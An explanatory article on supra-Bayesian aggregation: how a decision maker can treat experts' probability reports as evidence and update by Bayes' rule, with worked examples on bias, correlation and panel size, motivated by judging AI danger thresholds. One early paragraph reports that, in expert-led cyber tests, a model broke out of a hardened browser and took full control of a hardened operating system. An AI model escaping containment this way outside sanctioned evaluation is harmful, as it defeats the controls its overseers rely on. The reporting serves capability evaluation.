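# Treating expert opinions as evidence: supra-Bayesian aggregation of judgments about AI danger

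## What it means to treat an opinion as data

Supra-Bayesian aggregation is a method for combining several experts' opinions into a single probability. The decision maker, the person or body that has to act on the answer, starts with her own probability. She treats the experts' opinions as observations, much as she would readings from an instrument, and uses them to revise her probability by Bayes' rule. The more familiar alternative is to average the opinions. Both methods come from statistics and risk analysis. They matter for AI safety because developers and regulators must now judge whether a particular model has crossed a danger threshold, and the experts they ask do not always agree.

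Two AI companies made such judgments in August and September 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets when given only a general goal. The company cited its own test results and expert assessments. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level. By then, in expert-led tests, the model had broken out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

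The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model's capabilities and risks. In it, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model could not stand in for the rare specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Experts had scored the model's uplift, meaning how much it increases a user's ability to cause harm, on a scale from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, which matches a 3 on the scale. A third gave it 0, the score for a model that offers nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search. The average of these scores is 2, which matches none of the three chemists' assessments.

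The cyber question was easier to settle because a working break-in is itself strong evidence. Nobody can run the corresponding test for a new weapon, so we have to rely more on opinion and need to know whose opinion is good. In other fields, organisers find this out by asking experts calibration questions, whose answers are already known or soon will be, and measuring how well each expert does. Cooke's Classical model, which Hartley and French (2020) describe as the usual benchmark in *A Bayesian method for calibration and aggregation of expert judgement*, weights experts by their performance on these questions. No such questions exist for catastrophic AI hazards, because nobody can list past models and mark which of them would have enabled an attack.

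Without such questions, the easiest course is to give every expert equal weight. This is a form of pooling, which means computing one probability from several by a fixed averaging formula. Using equal weights is quick, and anyone can check the arithmetic. But Hartley and French point out that it leaves no explicit place for the decision maker's own beliefs (at most she can join the panel as one more expert), and that it ignores known biases and the tendency of experts to err together.

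### Odds, likelihoods and Bayes' rule

A probability of 10% can also be written as odds of 1 to 9, which is the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of that ratio, ln(1/9), or about −2.20. A log-odds of zero corresponds to a probability of 50%, and negative values correspond to lower probabilities. Log-odds are useful because independent pieces of evidence add on this scale.

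Bayes' rule connects the decision maker's prior, which is her probability before she hears the evidence, with her posterior, which is her probability afterwards. To use it she has to answer two questions. How probable was this evidence if the event is true? How probable was it if the event is false? Each answer is a likelihood, and dividing the answer for "true" by the answer for "false" gives the likelihood ratio. Then

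posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

and, in logarithms,

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + ln(likelihood ratio).

In supra-Bayesian aggregation, the evidence is what the experts reported. The likelihood is therefore a belief about the experts, namely how likely they would be to report these numbers if the model were dangerous and if it were not. Hartley and French call working out this likelihood the key challenge of the approach, and give its difficulty as one reason practitioners have used pooling more.

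### An invented panel

In an invented example, a decision maker has to judge whether a new model gives serious uplift, under a definition she fixed in advance. Her prior is 10%. Four experts, A to D, investigate and report 5%, 20%, 30% and 60%.

| | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision maker's prior | 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| Expert A | 5% | 1 to 19 | −2.94 |
| Expert B | 20% | 1 to 4 | −1.39 |
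| Expert C | 30% | 3 to 7 | −0.85 |
| Expert D | 60% | 3 to 2 | +0.41 |

The arithmetic average of the four reports is about 29%. Geometric pooling, which for a yes-or-no event means averaging the log-odds and converting the result back to a probability, gives about 23%. Neither figure depends on the decision maker's prior or on anything she knows about A, B, C and D.

To treat the reports as data, she also has to estimate how likely she was to hear them if the model gives serious uplift and if it does not. Suppose she puts the chance of hearing roughly these answers at 3% if it does and 1% if it does not. Both numbers are small because four people could have said many other things, but only their ratio matters. The likelihood ratio is 3, so her odds go from 1:9 to 3:9, and her posterior is 25%. With a likelihood ratio of 9 she would end at 50%, and with a ratio of 1 she would stay at 10%.

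The ratio could also be below 1. She might have expected a truly dangerous model to alarm nearly everyone, with most of the panel reporting well over 50%. Three answers of 30% or less would then be reassuring. If she judged them half as probable under serious uplift as without it, her probability would fall to about 5%, even though three of the four experts reported more than her prior. The reports alone do not determine her posterior. To reach the panel's average of 29%, she would need a likelihood ratio of about 3.6, which she may or may not have reason to accept.

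### The expert as an instrument

The decision maker treats D's report of 60% as an action to explain, either by the model being dangerous or by something about D, rather than as the probability of serious uplift. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018), a survey of research on how people learn from advice, describes the expert in this tradition as a non-strategic mechanism that generates data. The expert normally reports honestly, and the decision maker has no access to what the expert observed.

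A report therefore need not be a probability. The chemists' scores for Mythos 5.1 could serve as evidence without being converted, provided the decision maker could say how probable that pattern of scores would be from those three people in either case. A formula for averaging probabilities cannot take a score of 3 as an input.

The assumption of honesty is a limitation. Valsecchi contrasts this tradition with game theory, where the adviser may have aims of his own. In Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model, an adviser whose interests differ from the listener's never passes on everything he knows, and in equilibrium the listener learns only which of a limited number of ranges contains the truth. Members of a panel on AI danger may well have a stake in the verdict, as employees, competitors or public critics of the developer. French's lecture slides, *Expert Judgement*, list conflicts of interest,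 social pressure and competition between experts among the things a Bayesian decision maker has to consider. She can account for them only through the likelihood. If she thinks A would have reported 5% whatever the AI model could do, A's report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change her opinion.

### Where the method came from

*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) credits Stone with introducing the "opinion pool", the technical name for averaging opinions, in 1961. Robert Winkler's *The consensus of subjective probability distributions* followed in 1968, and in 1974 Peter Morris gave the use of experts an explicitly Bayesian basis. According to Valsecchi, Morris saw consulting an expert as similar to performing an experiment. A scientist should be able to say before an experiment which results she would expect under each hypothesis. Likewise, a decision maker should know before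 reading the experts' answers what she would expect them to say if the model were dangerous and if it were harmless.

In *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977), Morris proved that, for a single calibrated expert and a continuous quantity, the decision maker should multiply her own probability distribution by the expert's and rescale the product so that the total probability is one. (A calibrated expert is, roughly, one whose stated probabilities she can take at face value.) He derived a similar multiplicative rule for a panel. He also showed that one composite distribution can carry the joint information in all the reports, and that the decision maker should treat it as if it came from one calibrated expert.

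Dennis Lindley, Simon French, Winkler and others later built models from the normal distribution, which French recommends as easy to work with when experts' errors are correlated. Hartley and French write that early Bayesian models treated experts as completely exchangeable and left out calibration, and that the posteriors were often far too narrow. A decision maker who relied on such a posterior would have been far too confident. They also report that the methods were too sensitive to the inputs.

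The origin of the term "supra-Bayesian" is less certain than that of the method, but it probably goes back to Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, which discussed a "supra decision maker" standing above the members of a group. "Supra" is Latin for "above", and the supra-Bayesian is above the experts in the sense that their probabilities are objects in her own model. The term has since come to be used more broadly. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), a review of ways to get probabilities from experts, applies it even when there is only one expert.

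### Data, prior, or one term in an average

Expert B's 20% can be used in three different ways, and discussions of expert judgment often fail to distinguish them. French asks his audience, "Probability or Data?"

If the decision maker treats B's answer as data, she uses it to update a probability she already held. If she treats it as a prior, she has no probability of her own or sets it aside, so she starts from what the experts believe and updates on later measurements. If she treats it as one term in an average, she updates nothing, and the result is a summary of the panel. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021), another review, describes the Bayesian method as treating each expert's prior as new data. This is correct but confusing on first reading, because the same number is a prior for B and data for the decision maker.

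Suppose that after hearing the panel, the decision maker runs a trial of the model, and the result is four times as probable under serious uplift as without it. If she treated the reports as data with a likelihood ratio of 3, she goes from 10% to 25%, and the trial then takes her to 57%. If she instead adopted the panel's 29% as her prior, the trial takes her to 62%. These results are close only because a ratio of 3 happens to put her near the panel's average. Had she thought the panel uninformative, the trial would have taken her from 10% to 31%, about half the 62% she would reach by adopting the panel's average. Both methods require that the experts had not seen the trial result before they reported. If they had, their answers would already reflect it, and multiplying the odds by four would count it twice.

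*Prior knowledge elicitation* describes a further variant, in which the expert's answers are data about the expert's own belief. People answer inconsistently, and a statistician can treat the inconsistencies as noise around what the expert really thinks. This is a sensible way to measure D's opinion more precisely, but it doesn't establish how much that opinion bears on whether the model is dangerous.

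### Who is deciding

French also classifies situations by who has to decide, a scheme that goes back to a 1983 conference in Valencia. In what he calls the expert problem, one decision maker consults experts and is responsible for the decision. Supra-Bayesian aggregation belongs here because the calculation can use the decision maker's prior and likelihoods.

In the group decision problem, the people who hold the opinions must also decide together, and each has preferences as well as probabilities. They can combine these into a group probability and a group preference, vote, bargain, or imagine an altruistic outsider who decides for them. French doubts that any formula can solve the problem. Arrow's theorem and related results show that seemingly reasonable rules for combining individual rankings lead to contradictions, and he concludes that groups should focus on how they reach agreement.

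A danger threshold can involve both problems. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes expert recommendations about safeguards. Whoever receives a recommendation faces an expert problem. The group's members face the other problem, because they have to agree on what to recommend and none of them automatically has the standing to treat the others' views as data.

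In French's remaining case, the textbook problem, experts publish their views for readers they will never meet, with no particular decision in mind. Hartley and French say that an analysis for an unknown reader should give the view of a "rational scientist", with a prior as uninformative as possible. For the invented panel, if "uninformative" means 50%, a likelihood ratio of 3 leads to 75%, whereas the decision maker who began at 10% reached 25% on the same reports. French advises experts who publish for unknown readers to give each individual judgment, together with calibration data and the experts' backgrounds. A reader who has only the panel's average cannot recover the four reports, and so cannot assess how probable they were.

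## One expert: bias, spread and the worth of a report

Suppose the decision maker consults a single expert, who will either raise the alarm about a model or reassure her. Her prior probability that the model is dangerous is 10%. She considers the expert an habitual alarmist, and thinks he would raise the alarm with probability 0.9 if the model were dangerous and 0.6 if it were not. His alarm therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and raises her probability only to 14%. His reassurance has a ratio of 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, and lowers her probability from 10% to below 3%.

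A habitual sceptic has the opposite effect. Suppose he would raise the alarm with probability 0.3 if the model were dangerous and 0.05 if it were not. An alarm from him raises her probability that the model is dangerous to 40%, while his reassurance leaves it at 7.6%.

| Report | Chance of hearing it | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmist raises the alarm | 63% | 1.5 | 14.3% |
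| Alarmist reassures | 37% | 0.25 | 2.7% |
| Sceptic raises the alarm | 7.5% | 6 | 40% |
| Sceptic reassures | 92.5% | 0.74 | 7.6% |

With both experts, the report she expected less moves her further, because her posterior, averaged over everything she might hear, has to equal her prior. (If she expected to end up at 12% on average, she would already have reason to believe 12%.) The sceptic has a 7.5% chance of raising her probability by 30 points and a 92.5% chance of lowering it by about 2.4 points, so the expected rise and fall cancel out. A report she was almost sure to hear cannot move her far, but a rare report may not move her at all. If an expert raises the alarm at random one time in twenty, his alarms have a likelihood ratio of 1 and leave her probability unchanged.

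Which of the two she should consult depends on what she has to decide. If she would restrict the model when her probability is 30% or more, only the sceptic can change her decision. If she would restrict it at 5% or more, only the alarmist can, because only a reassuring report from him would take her probability below 5%. *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion* (DeGroot, 1987) describes when one expert is better for every decision. Roughly, this happens when adding random noise to the better expert's reports would reproduce the statistical pattern of the other's. Many pairs of experts, including the alarmist and the sceptic, cannot be ranked this way.

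### A model for any reported probability

Most experts can name any probability, so the decision maker needs a likelihood for every number she might hear. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, derive all of these likelihoods from two normal distributions on the log-odds scale. They prefer log-odds partly because log-odds, like a normal variable, can take any value, while probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. They also think constant error size is a more reasonable assumption for log-odds, since people assess probabilities near 0 or 1 more precisely, in absolute terms, than those around a half.

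The expert's report has log-odds y. The decision maker expects y to be around m1 if the model is dangerous and around m0 if it is not, with variance s² in both cases. To choose m1, she can ask herself a question that Valsecchi describes: what would she expect the expert to report if an honest clairvoyant told her that the event will occur? To choose m0, she can ask what she would expect if the clairvoyant told her that it will not.

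The logarithm of a normal density is −(y − m)²/2s² plus a constant. The constant is the same in both cases, so it drops out when she subtracts one from the other:

ln(likelihood ratio) = [(y − m0)² − (y − m1)²] / 2s²

Multiplying out the squares and adding her prior log-odds, L0, gives

posterior log-odds = L0 + ((m1 − m0)/s²) × (y − (m1 + m0)/2).

The last bracket measures how far the report is from the midpoint between m1 and m0. A report at the midpoint does not change her opinion. The fraction in front is the weight she gives to each unit of distance from the midpoint.

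A constant bias raises m1 and m0 by the same amount, which moves the neutral point but doesn't change the weight. Spread affects only the weight, which halves when the variance doubles. The table gives her posterior, from a prior of 10%, after a report of 60% or 5% from one of four experts. The baseline expert has m1 = −1.2, m0 = −3.2 and a variance of 2.

| Expert | Typical report if dangerous | Typical report if not | Variance | Posterior after 60% | Posterior after 5% |
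|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 23% | 4% | 2 | 60% | 5% |
| Biased upwards by 1 | 45% | 10% | 2 | 36% | 1.9% |
| More erratic | 23% | 4% | 4 | 29% | 7.1% |
| Steadier | 23% | 4% | 1 | 95% | 2.4% |

With the steadier expert, she ends at 95% although he said only 60%. This is correct because his report is 1.6 standard deviations above what she expected for a dangerous model, but 3.6 above what she expected for a harmless one. Lindley and colleagues give a milder example, in which a listener with a prior of 50% hears a forecaster give an 82% chance of rain and moves to 92%.

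A bias of known size does no harm, because the decision maker can subtract it. If she is unsure of its size, her uncertainty adds to the spread. Suppose she expects the biased expert to report one unit too high but attaches a variance of 2 to that guess. The total variance is then 4, and after he reports 60%, her probability is 20% instead of 36%.

Lindley and colleagues also separate two sources of spread. An expert's considered opinion may be wrong, and he may state it imprecisely. In their rain example, the first has a variance of 1 and the second 0.25. The decision maker can reduce the second by asking him again in a different form, provided the errors in his statements are independent. Two answers would bring the total variance from 1.25 to 1.125, but no number of answers could bring it below 1.

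Using the same variance for dangerous and harmless AI models keeps the algebra simple. It also means that, as long as m1 is above m0, a higher report is always stronger evidence of danger. A decision maker who would take a report of 99.99% as the sign of a crank needs a different assumption. If she thought experts' reports varied more when an AI model was harmless, a sufficiently extreme report would lower her probability of danger.

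### When to adopt the expert's probability

Deference means adopting the expert's probability as one's own. In the formula, the posterior log-odds must then equal y for every possible y. This requires a weight of exactly 1, and whatever is left over after y must cancel out. So she defers exactly when

m1 − m0 = s² and (m1 + m0)/2 = L0.

The baseline expert meets both conditions. His means differ by 2, which is also his variance, and their midpoint of −2.2 is the log-odds of her 10% prior. If she defers to an expert, his neutral report must equal her prior. An expert whose typical reports are symmetric around 50% (m1 = −m0) has a neutral report of 50%, so someone who starts at 10% cannot defer to him.

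Lindley and colleagues considered a 50% prior and a symmetric expert, and wrote that they knew of no simple interpretation for the remaining condition on the variance. Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995) offer a way to understand it in *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions*. They prove that a decision maker should adopt an expert's probability, whatever the shape of the distributions, if the two once had the same information and the same probabilities for everything, and only the expert has learned more since.

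In the log-odds model, such an expert starts from L0 and adds the log likelihood ratio of his private evidence. If this log ratio is normal with variance s², its mean must be s²/2 when the event is true and −s²/2 when it is false. By definition, a log likelihood ratio of z is e^z times as probable when the event is true as when it is false, and only these means satisfy that. So m1 is L0 + s²/2 and m0 is L0 − s²/2, and both conditions hold.

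This makes spread harder to interpret. In the table, more spread made an expert less informative because m1 and m0 stayed fixed. But among experts to whom she defers, the gap between m1 and m0 grows with the variance, so more spread makes an expert more informative. DeGroot likewise concludes that the best of these experts are the ones whose predictions she is least able to guess. His ideal is a forecaster who says only 0 or 1 and is always right. If her prior is 10%, she would expect this forecaster to say 1 with probability 10%.

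Whether a decision maker defers to an expert depends on her prior as well as her view of the expert. A colleague who assigned the baseline expert the same m1, m0 and s² but had a prior of 50% would go to 93% on hearing his 60%. Valsecchi distinguishes a "frequency-calibrated" expert, whose events come true as often as he says, from one whose opinion the decision maker would adopt. An expert could be perfectly frequency-calibrated and still lack something the decision maker knows about the model in question.

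### Constant, contrary and redundant experts

If an expert gives the same answer about every model, m1 equals m0 and his report has no weight. DeGroot considers a special case, the "useless forecaster", who always repeats the decision maker's prior. She can safely adopt his number because it is already hers, so her willingness to defer to an expert doesn't show that he is worth consulting.

An expert whose answers barely vary can still be extremely informative. Lindley and colleagues imagine a meteorologist who gives a 60% chance of rain before every rainy day and 40% before every dry one. He never sounds confident, but anyone who knows this pattern can be certain of rain when he says 60%.

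Suppose an expert is usually wrong. He raises the alarm with probability 0.2 if the model is dangerous and 0.8 if it is harmless. In the log-odds model, m1 would be below m0 and the weight would be negative. His alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.25 and lowers her probability of danger from 10% to 2.7%, while his reassurance has a ratio of 4 and raises it to 31%. He is exactly as useful as an expert with the two alarm probabilities swapped. An average with positive weights could only move her towards what he said.

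But she can use him this way only if she is confident that he gets things backwards. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that he is reliably right, with the two probabilities swapped. Then the chance of an alarm, averaged over both possibilities, is 0.5 whether or not the model is dangerous, so she learns nothing from his report.

Redundancy is more troublesome because it can be hard to detect. Suppose the decision maker and the expert both started with odds of 1 to 27, or about 3.6%, that a model is dangerous. She then saw a test result from the developer that was three times as probable for a dangerous model as for a safe one, which raised her odds to 1 to 9, her 10% prior. The expert ran his own experiment and reports odds of 4 to 9, about 31%.

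Her conclusion should depend on whether he also saw the developer's test. He needed evidence with a combined ratio of 12 to move from 1:27 to 4:9. If he saw the test, it supplied a factor of 3 and his experiment a factor of 4. She has already counted the test, so she should multiply her own odds by 4, which brings her to his 31%. If he did not see the test, his experiment supplied the full factor of 12, so she should multiply her odds by 12, which gives 12:9, or 57%.

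If she takes him to be independent when he has seen the test, she counts it twice and arrives at 57% when she should be at 31%. If she defers to him when he hasn't seen it, she throws the test away and makes the opposite error. As long as their private evidence is independent once the truth is given, she can get the right answer from

combined odds = her odds × his odds ÷ the odds on what they both know.

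Frederic, Di Bacco and Lad (2012), in *Combining expert probabilities using the product of odds*, also separate what only the expert knows, what only the person consulting him knows, and what both know. They show that the product of the two people's odds is a sufficient statistic for all of this information, so she loses nothing by keeping only the product. But to turn it into a posterior, she still has to divide it by the part that comes from their shared information, and she can't work that out from the two probabilities alone.

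The decision maker can ask the expert what evidence he has seen. DeGroot notes that she can also tell him everything she knows before he answers. If he then weighs the evidence as she would, she can defer to him. When she has information that he lacks, Dawid and colleagues recommend that she count herself as a second expert. She then has to combine two opinions whose errors may be correlated.

Simon French raised a less obvious form of the problem when he suggested to Lindley and colleagues that the likelihood might depend on the decision maker's own prior. If she and the expert have usually agreed in the past, she should expect his report to be close to what she already thinks. Lindley and colleagues replied that data common to both might explain the agreement. In the extreme case, which Valsecchi also takes from French, the expert is a yes-man, and she changes her mind on hearing her own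 opinion repeated. If she starts at 10%, hears 10% from a yes-man, and interprets it with the likelihoods from the rain example (means of 1 and −1, variance 1.25), she would fall to 0.3% without having learned anything.

### Estimating a quantity

Sometimes the question is how large something is. A decision maker might want to know by how many percentage points a model raises novices' success rate on a laboratory task. She can then treat the expert's estimate as

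report = truth + bias + error,

where the error is normal with mean zero and variance s². Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, say that most of the early supra-Bayesian literature assumed normal errors.

Let her prior for the true value θ be normal with mean μ and variance v, and let the expert report x with known bias b. Multiplying her prior density by the likelihood gives an expression proportional to

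exp[−(θ − μ)²/2v − (x − b − θ)²/2s²].

Collecting the terms in θ and completing the square produces another normal distribution, with

posterior mean = [μ/v + (x − b)/s²] / [1/v + 1/s²]

posterior variance = 1 / [1/v + 1/s²].

She corrects the report for bias and then averages it with her prior mean, weighting each by one over its variance. Suppose her prior mean is 10 points, with a standard deviation of 10. An expert who usually overestimates by 10 reports 40, and his errors also have a standard deviation of 10. The corrected report is 30, and her posterior mean is 20 points, with a standard deviation of about 7. If his errors had a standard deviation of 20, her posterior mean would be 14.

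In this model, her posterior mean always lies between her prior mean and the corrected report. For an event, by contrast, her posterior probability could be more extreme than both her prior probability and the expert's. The posterior variance does not depend on x. If the expert had reported 80, her mean would have been 40, still with a standard deviation of 7, although a report so far from her expectations might reasonably have made her doubt her view of him. The bias need not be constant. In *Calibrating Expert Assessments Using Hierarchical Gaussian Process Models*, Perälä and colleagues let it vary with the true value and with the expert's background.

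If a calibrated expert reports a probability distribution, the decision maker can use Morris's rule from *Combining Expert Judgments* and multiply his density by her own. For this to agree with Bayes' rule, the expert's density must have the same shape as her likelihood. If he puts twice as much density on 30 points as on 20, she must think him twice as likely to give that report when the truth is 30 as when it is 20. In the normal model, he must have no bias, and the variance he states must equal the actual variance of his errors. Many experts state too small a variance, and correcting this requires data on their past errors.

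So "calibrated" here cannot mean that she would adopt his distribution as her own. Suppose the expert gives a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10. If she deferred to him, she would adopt those values. If she multiplies her distribution by his, she gets a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 7, because she combines his evidence with hers. In multiplying, she treats his distribution as evidence alone, as if he had started from a flat prior and knew nothing of what she knows.

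Multiplication works well for estimating an unknown success rate. Suppose the decision maker and the expert both start with a flat prior. The decision maker sees one of ten novices succeed at the task, and the expert sees three of ten others succeed. Multiplying their densities gives exactly the distribution that either would have reached by watching all twenty novices, four of whom succeeded. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Updating on the evidence of others*, credit Dietrich with showing in 2010 that the multiplication rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own when the opinions are about objective chances. But if both had watched the same ten novices and seen one succeed, multiplication would count this as two successes among twenty and make the decision maker more certain than she should be.

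For a yes-or-no event, the corresponding rule is to multiply the decision maker's odds by the expert's, so a report of 50% leaves her probability unchanged. If she starts at 10% and hears 30%, she would fall to 4.5%. But if the expert also started at 10% and moved to 30% on new evidence, the decision maker should have risen to 30%.

Morris later derived a multiplicative rule from axioms, hoping to spare the decision maker from having to assess a complicated likelihood. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* objects that the rule gives her no way to express how far her assessment and the expert's depend on each other. She has to calibrate the expert's information before multiplying, and doing that properly requires the likelihood assessment that Morris wanted to avoid.

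## Several experts: how shared information changes the answer

Four reports are weaker evidence than they seem if the experts have all read the same evaluation. The log-odds formula for one expert extends to a panel, but the decision maker needs one more number to measure how much information the experts share.

Suppose she would defer to each of n experts if she heard him alone. As in the single-expert case, she expects his report to average L0 + s²/2 if the AI model is dangerous and L0 − s²/2 if it is not, where L0 is her prior log-odds and s² is the variance of his report around the average in each case. Let r be the correlation between any two experts' errors. If all the experts share some evidence and each has the rest of his evidence to himself, r is the fraction of the variance that comes from the shared evidence.

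With equal spreads and equal correlations, she needs only the average of the reported log-odds, ȳ. The differences between the experts follow the same distribution whether or not the model is dangerous, so they tell her nothing more. The average has the same two expected values as a single report. To get its variance, she adds n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², then divides by n²:

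variance of the average = s²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

She can now treat the average as if one expert had reported it. The gap between the two expected values is still s², so the weight is s² divided by this variance, and the neutral report is still L0. This gives

posterior log-odds = L0 + n(ȳ − L0) / [1 + (n − 1)r].

The spread has cancelled out. The term n(ȳ − L0) is the sum of the differences between the experts' reports and her prior, and the term in square brackets reduces that sum to account for repetition among the reports.

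### The invented panel at different correlations

Experts A to D reported 5%, 20%, 30% and 60%, and the decision maker's prior was 10%. On the log-odds scale, A's report is 0.75 below her prior, and those of B, C and D are 0.81, 1.35 and 2.60 above it. The signed differences sum to 4.02.

| Correlation r | Equivalent number of independent experts | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
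| 0 | 4 | 55.5 | 86% |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 12.3 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 36% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 27% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 23% |

The four opinions are the same in every row. At r = 0, she adds up the evidence and goes to 86%, although no expert reported more than 60%. At r = 1, the discount equals n and she is left with the average log-odds, which is the geometric average of 23%. (Perfectly correlated experts with equal spreads would all report the same number, so the last row is strictly a limit that she can approach but not reach.)

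The posterior falls fastest when r is small. Raising r from 0 to 0.2 lowers the posterior by 28 percentage points, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 lowers it by only 12 or 13. A decision maker who assumes independence because the overlap seems slight can therefore make a large error, and this may be part of why early Bayesian models produced the overconfident posteriors that Hartley and French describe. But she doesn't always need a precise value of r. If she would restrict the model at a posterior of 30%, she only has to decide whether r is above or below about 0.66. The likelihood ratio of 3 that she used when she first heard these reports corresponds to an r of about 0.89, so she was implicitly treating the panel as little better than one expert.

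Using a single value of r also treats every pair of experts as equally correlated. Suppose A, B and C work at the same institute and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, while D's errors are independent of theirs. The three colleagues then count as 1.15 experts, and the posterior is 72%. If B, C and D are the colleagues and A is the outsider, the posterior is 25%. The average correlation across all pairs is 0.4 in both cases, and using 0.4 as r gives 41%. So the decision maker needs to know who shares information with whom, especially when the outsider is the one who disagrees.

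### Two experts with separate evidence

The formula assumes normal errors, but the result for independent experts holds more generally. Weatherson (2021), in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, explains it with an example. Carmen has an urn of 25 white and 25 black marbles. She picks one at random, marks it invisibly, and puts it in a jar with nine others drawn at random. An expert, Ivy, counts the colours in the jar and reports her probability that the marked marble is white. Each of the ten is equally likely to be the marked one, so if she sees seven white marbles, she reports 70%.

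Carmen then returns the nine unmarked marbles to the urn, draws nine new ones, and shows the jar to Zack, who also sees seven white marbles and reports 70%. A decision maker who hears both reports knows what each expert saw. A jar with seven white marbles is 7/3 times as probable if the marked marble is white as if it is black. Two such jars give a likelihood ratio of 49/9. The decision maker's prior odds were even, so her posterior is 49/58, or about 84%.

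Both experts said 70%, so this answer violates the unanimity principle, which requires her to adopt any probability they agree on. Averaging 70% and 70% could not produce this answer either, yet she reached it using only the contents of two jars.

Weatherson proves the general rule in two steps. Since she would defer to Ivy alone, Ivy's report must move her odds from her prior odds to Ivy's odds, which means that its likelihood ratio is Ivy's odds divided by the prior odds. The same is true of Zack. If their evidence is independent once the truth is given, she can multiply the two ratios, and so

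posterior odds = Ivy's odds × Zack's odds ÷ prior odds.

Kenny Easwaran and colleagues derived a more general version in 2016. The proof assumes only deference and independence, not a normal distribution, so the panel's 86% at r = 0 would stay the same if the errors were distributed differently. The figures for intermediate correlations might change.

### When the experts share some of their evidence

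Experts usually share some training or data. If the decision maker knows what they share, she can update on it first, then use the result as her prior when she applies the independence rule. For the invented panel, she would multiply the four reported odds and divide the product by the cube of the odds that the shared evidence alone would justify.

Suppose all four experts read a test report that would by itself have moved her from 10% to 20%. She then ends at 35%. If the report would have moved her to 30%, she ends at just under 10%, because most of the experts stayed at or below 30% after seeing their private evidence, and A went far below. If the report was reassuring and would have lowered her to 5%, she ends at 98%, because three of the four became much more worried than the report alone would have made them. These answers range more widely than those in the table because she now knows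 what the shared evidence was, not just how much of it there was.

Weatherson points out that a non-expert often can't do this because she lacks the experts' training. In his next case, the decision maker therefore knows only how much information the experts share. After Ivy has seen the jar, Carmen replaces some of the nine unmarked marbles. If both experts report 70% and Carmen replaced none, the right answer is 70%. An exact calculation gives 74% if she replaced three, 77% if she replaced five, and 84% if she replaced all nine.

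Weatherson noticed that the answer rises almost in a straight line as Carmen replaces more marbles. He therefore proposes a shortcut, in which k is the decision maker's guess at the proportion of the evidence that is independent:

posterior ≈ (1 − k) × geometric average + k × answer for independent experts.

With two reports of 70% and k = 0.5, the shortcut gives 77%, the same as the exact figure for five replaced marbles. The correlation formula with r = 0.5 gives 76%, so the choice of method hardly matters here.

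For a larger panel, the shortcut and the correlation formula can give very different answers. If the decision maker applied the shortcut to A, B, C and D with k = 0.5, she would get about 55%, halfway between 23% and 86%, whereas the correlation formula gives 36%. Weatherson does not recommend using the shortcut this way. He says the number of quantities needed to describe how experts are connected roughly doubles with each expert added, and that he doesn't yet know what a good approximation would look like. The normal model avoids this growth by assuming that correlations between pairs describe all of the overlap. Four experts then require six correlations, or one if the decision maker assumes they are all equal.

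### One expert knows more, but which?

In Weatherson's third case, Carmen fills a jar with the marked marble and 19 others, and flips a coin to decide which expert sees it. She then removes ten unmarked marbles and shows what is left to the other expert. The expert who sees the smaller jar is better informed. Only ten marbles could now be the marked one, and for anyone who knows their colours, the ten that Carmen removed are irrelevant. A decision maker who knew which expert was which would adopt the better-informed probability and ignore the other, but she hears only the two numbers. (The expert with the larger jar rounds to the nearest 10%, since a report of 75% could not have come from a jar of ten.)

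The decision maker should nearly always follow the expert whose report is further from the prior of 50%. If the reports are 40% and 80%, the correct posterior is 80%, and if they are 60% and 90%, it is 90%. Weatherson takes this rule from Benjamin Levinstein, who calls it Thrasymachus' Principle. Strong evidence leads to strong opinions, so an expert close to the prior has probably not seen what the other has. When the two reports are similarly strong, the correct posterior lies between them. Reports of 50% and 60% give 56%, and reports of 30% and 70% give 50%. Weatherson suggests following the clearly stronger opinion if there is one and taking the geometric average otherwise.

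If one expert on the invented panel had evidence that made the other three experts' evidence irrelevant, the decision maker should probably move most of the way to D's 60%, the report furthest from her prior in log-odds. This assumes that she would adopt any expert's probability if she heard from that expert alone. If she suspects that D holds strong opinions on most subjects, she would not adopt his 60% even then, and its distance from her prior would no longer be a sign of better evidence.

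In all three cases, neither expert knows the other's opinion. Weatherson leaves open what to do when they do. An argument that goes back to Robert Aumann in 1976 shows that experts in models like these must end up agreeing if they know each other's probabilities. A panel that has met, compared answers and still ranges from 5% to 60% therefore does not fit the model. Weatherson suspects that nobody could rationally be disposed to defer to two experts she knows would agree to disagree.

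### How much a larger panel can add

When opinions conflict, consulting more people helps only to a limited extent if their judgments are correlated. According to the correlation formula, n experts are equivalent to n/[1 + (n − 1)r] independent ones. As n grows, this number approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

| Correlation r | 4 experts | 10 experts | 100 experts | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
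| 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.18 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

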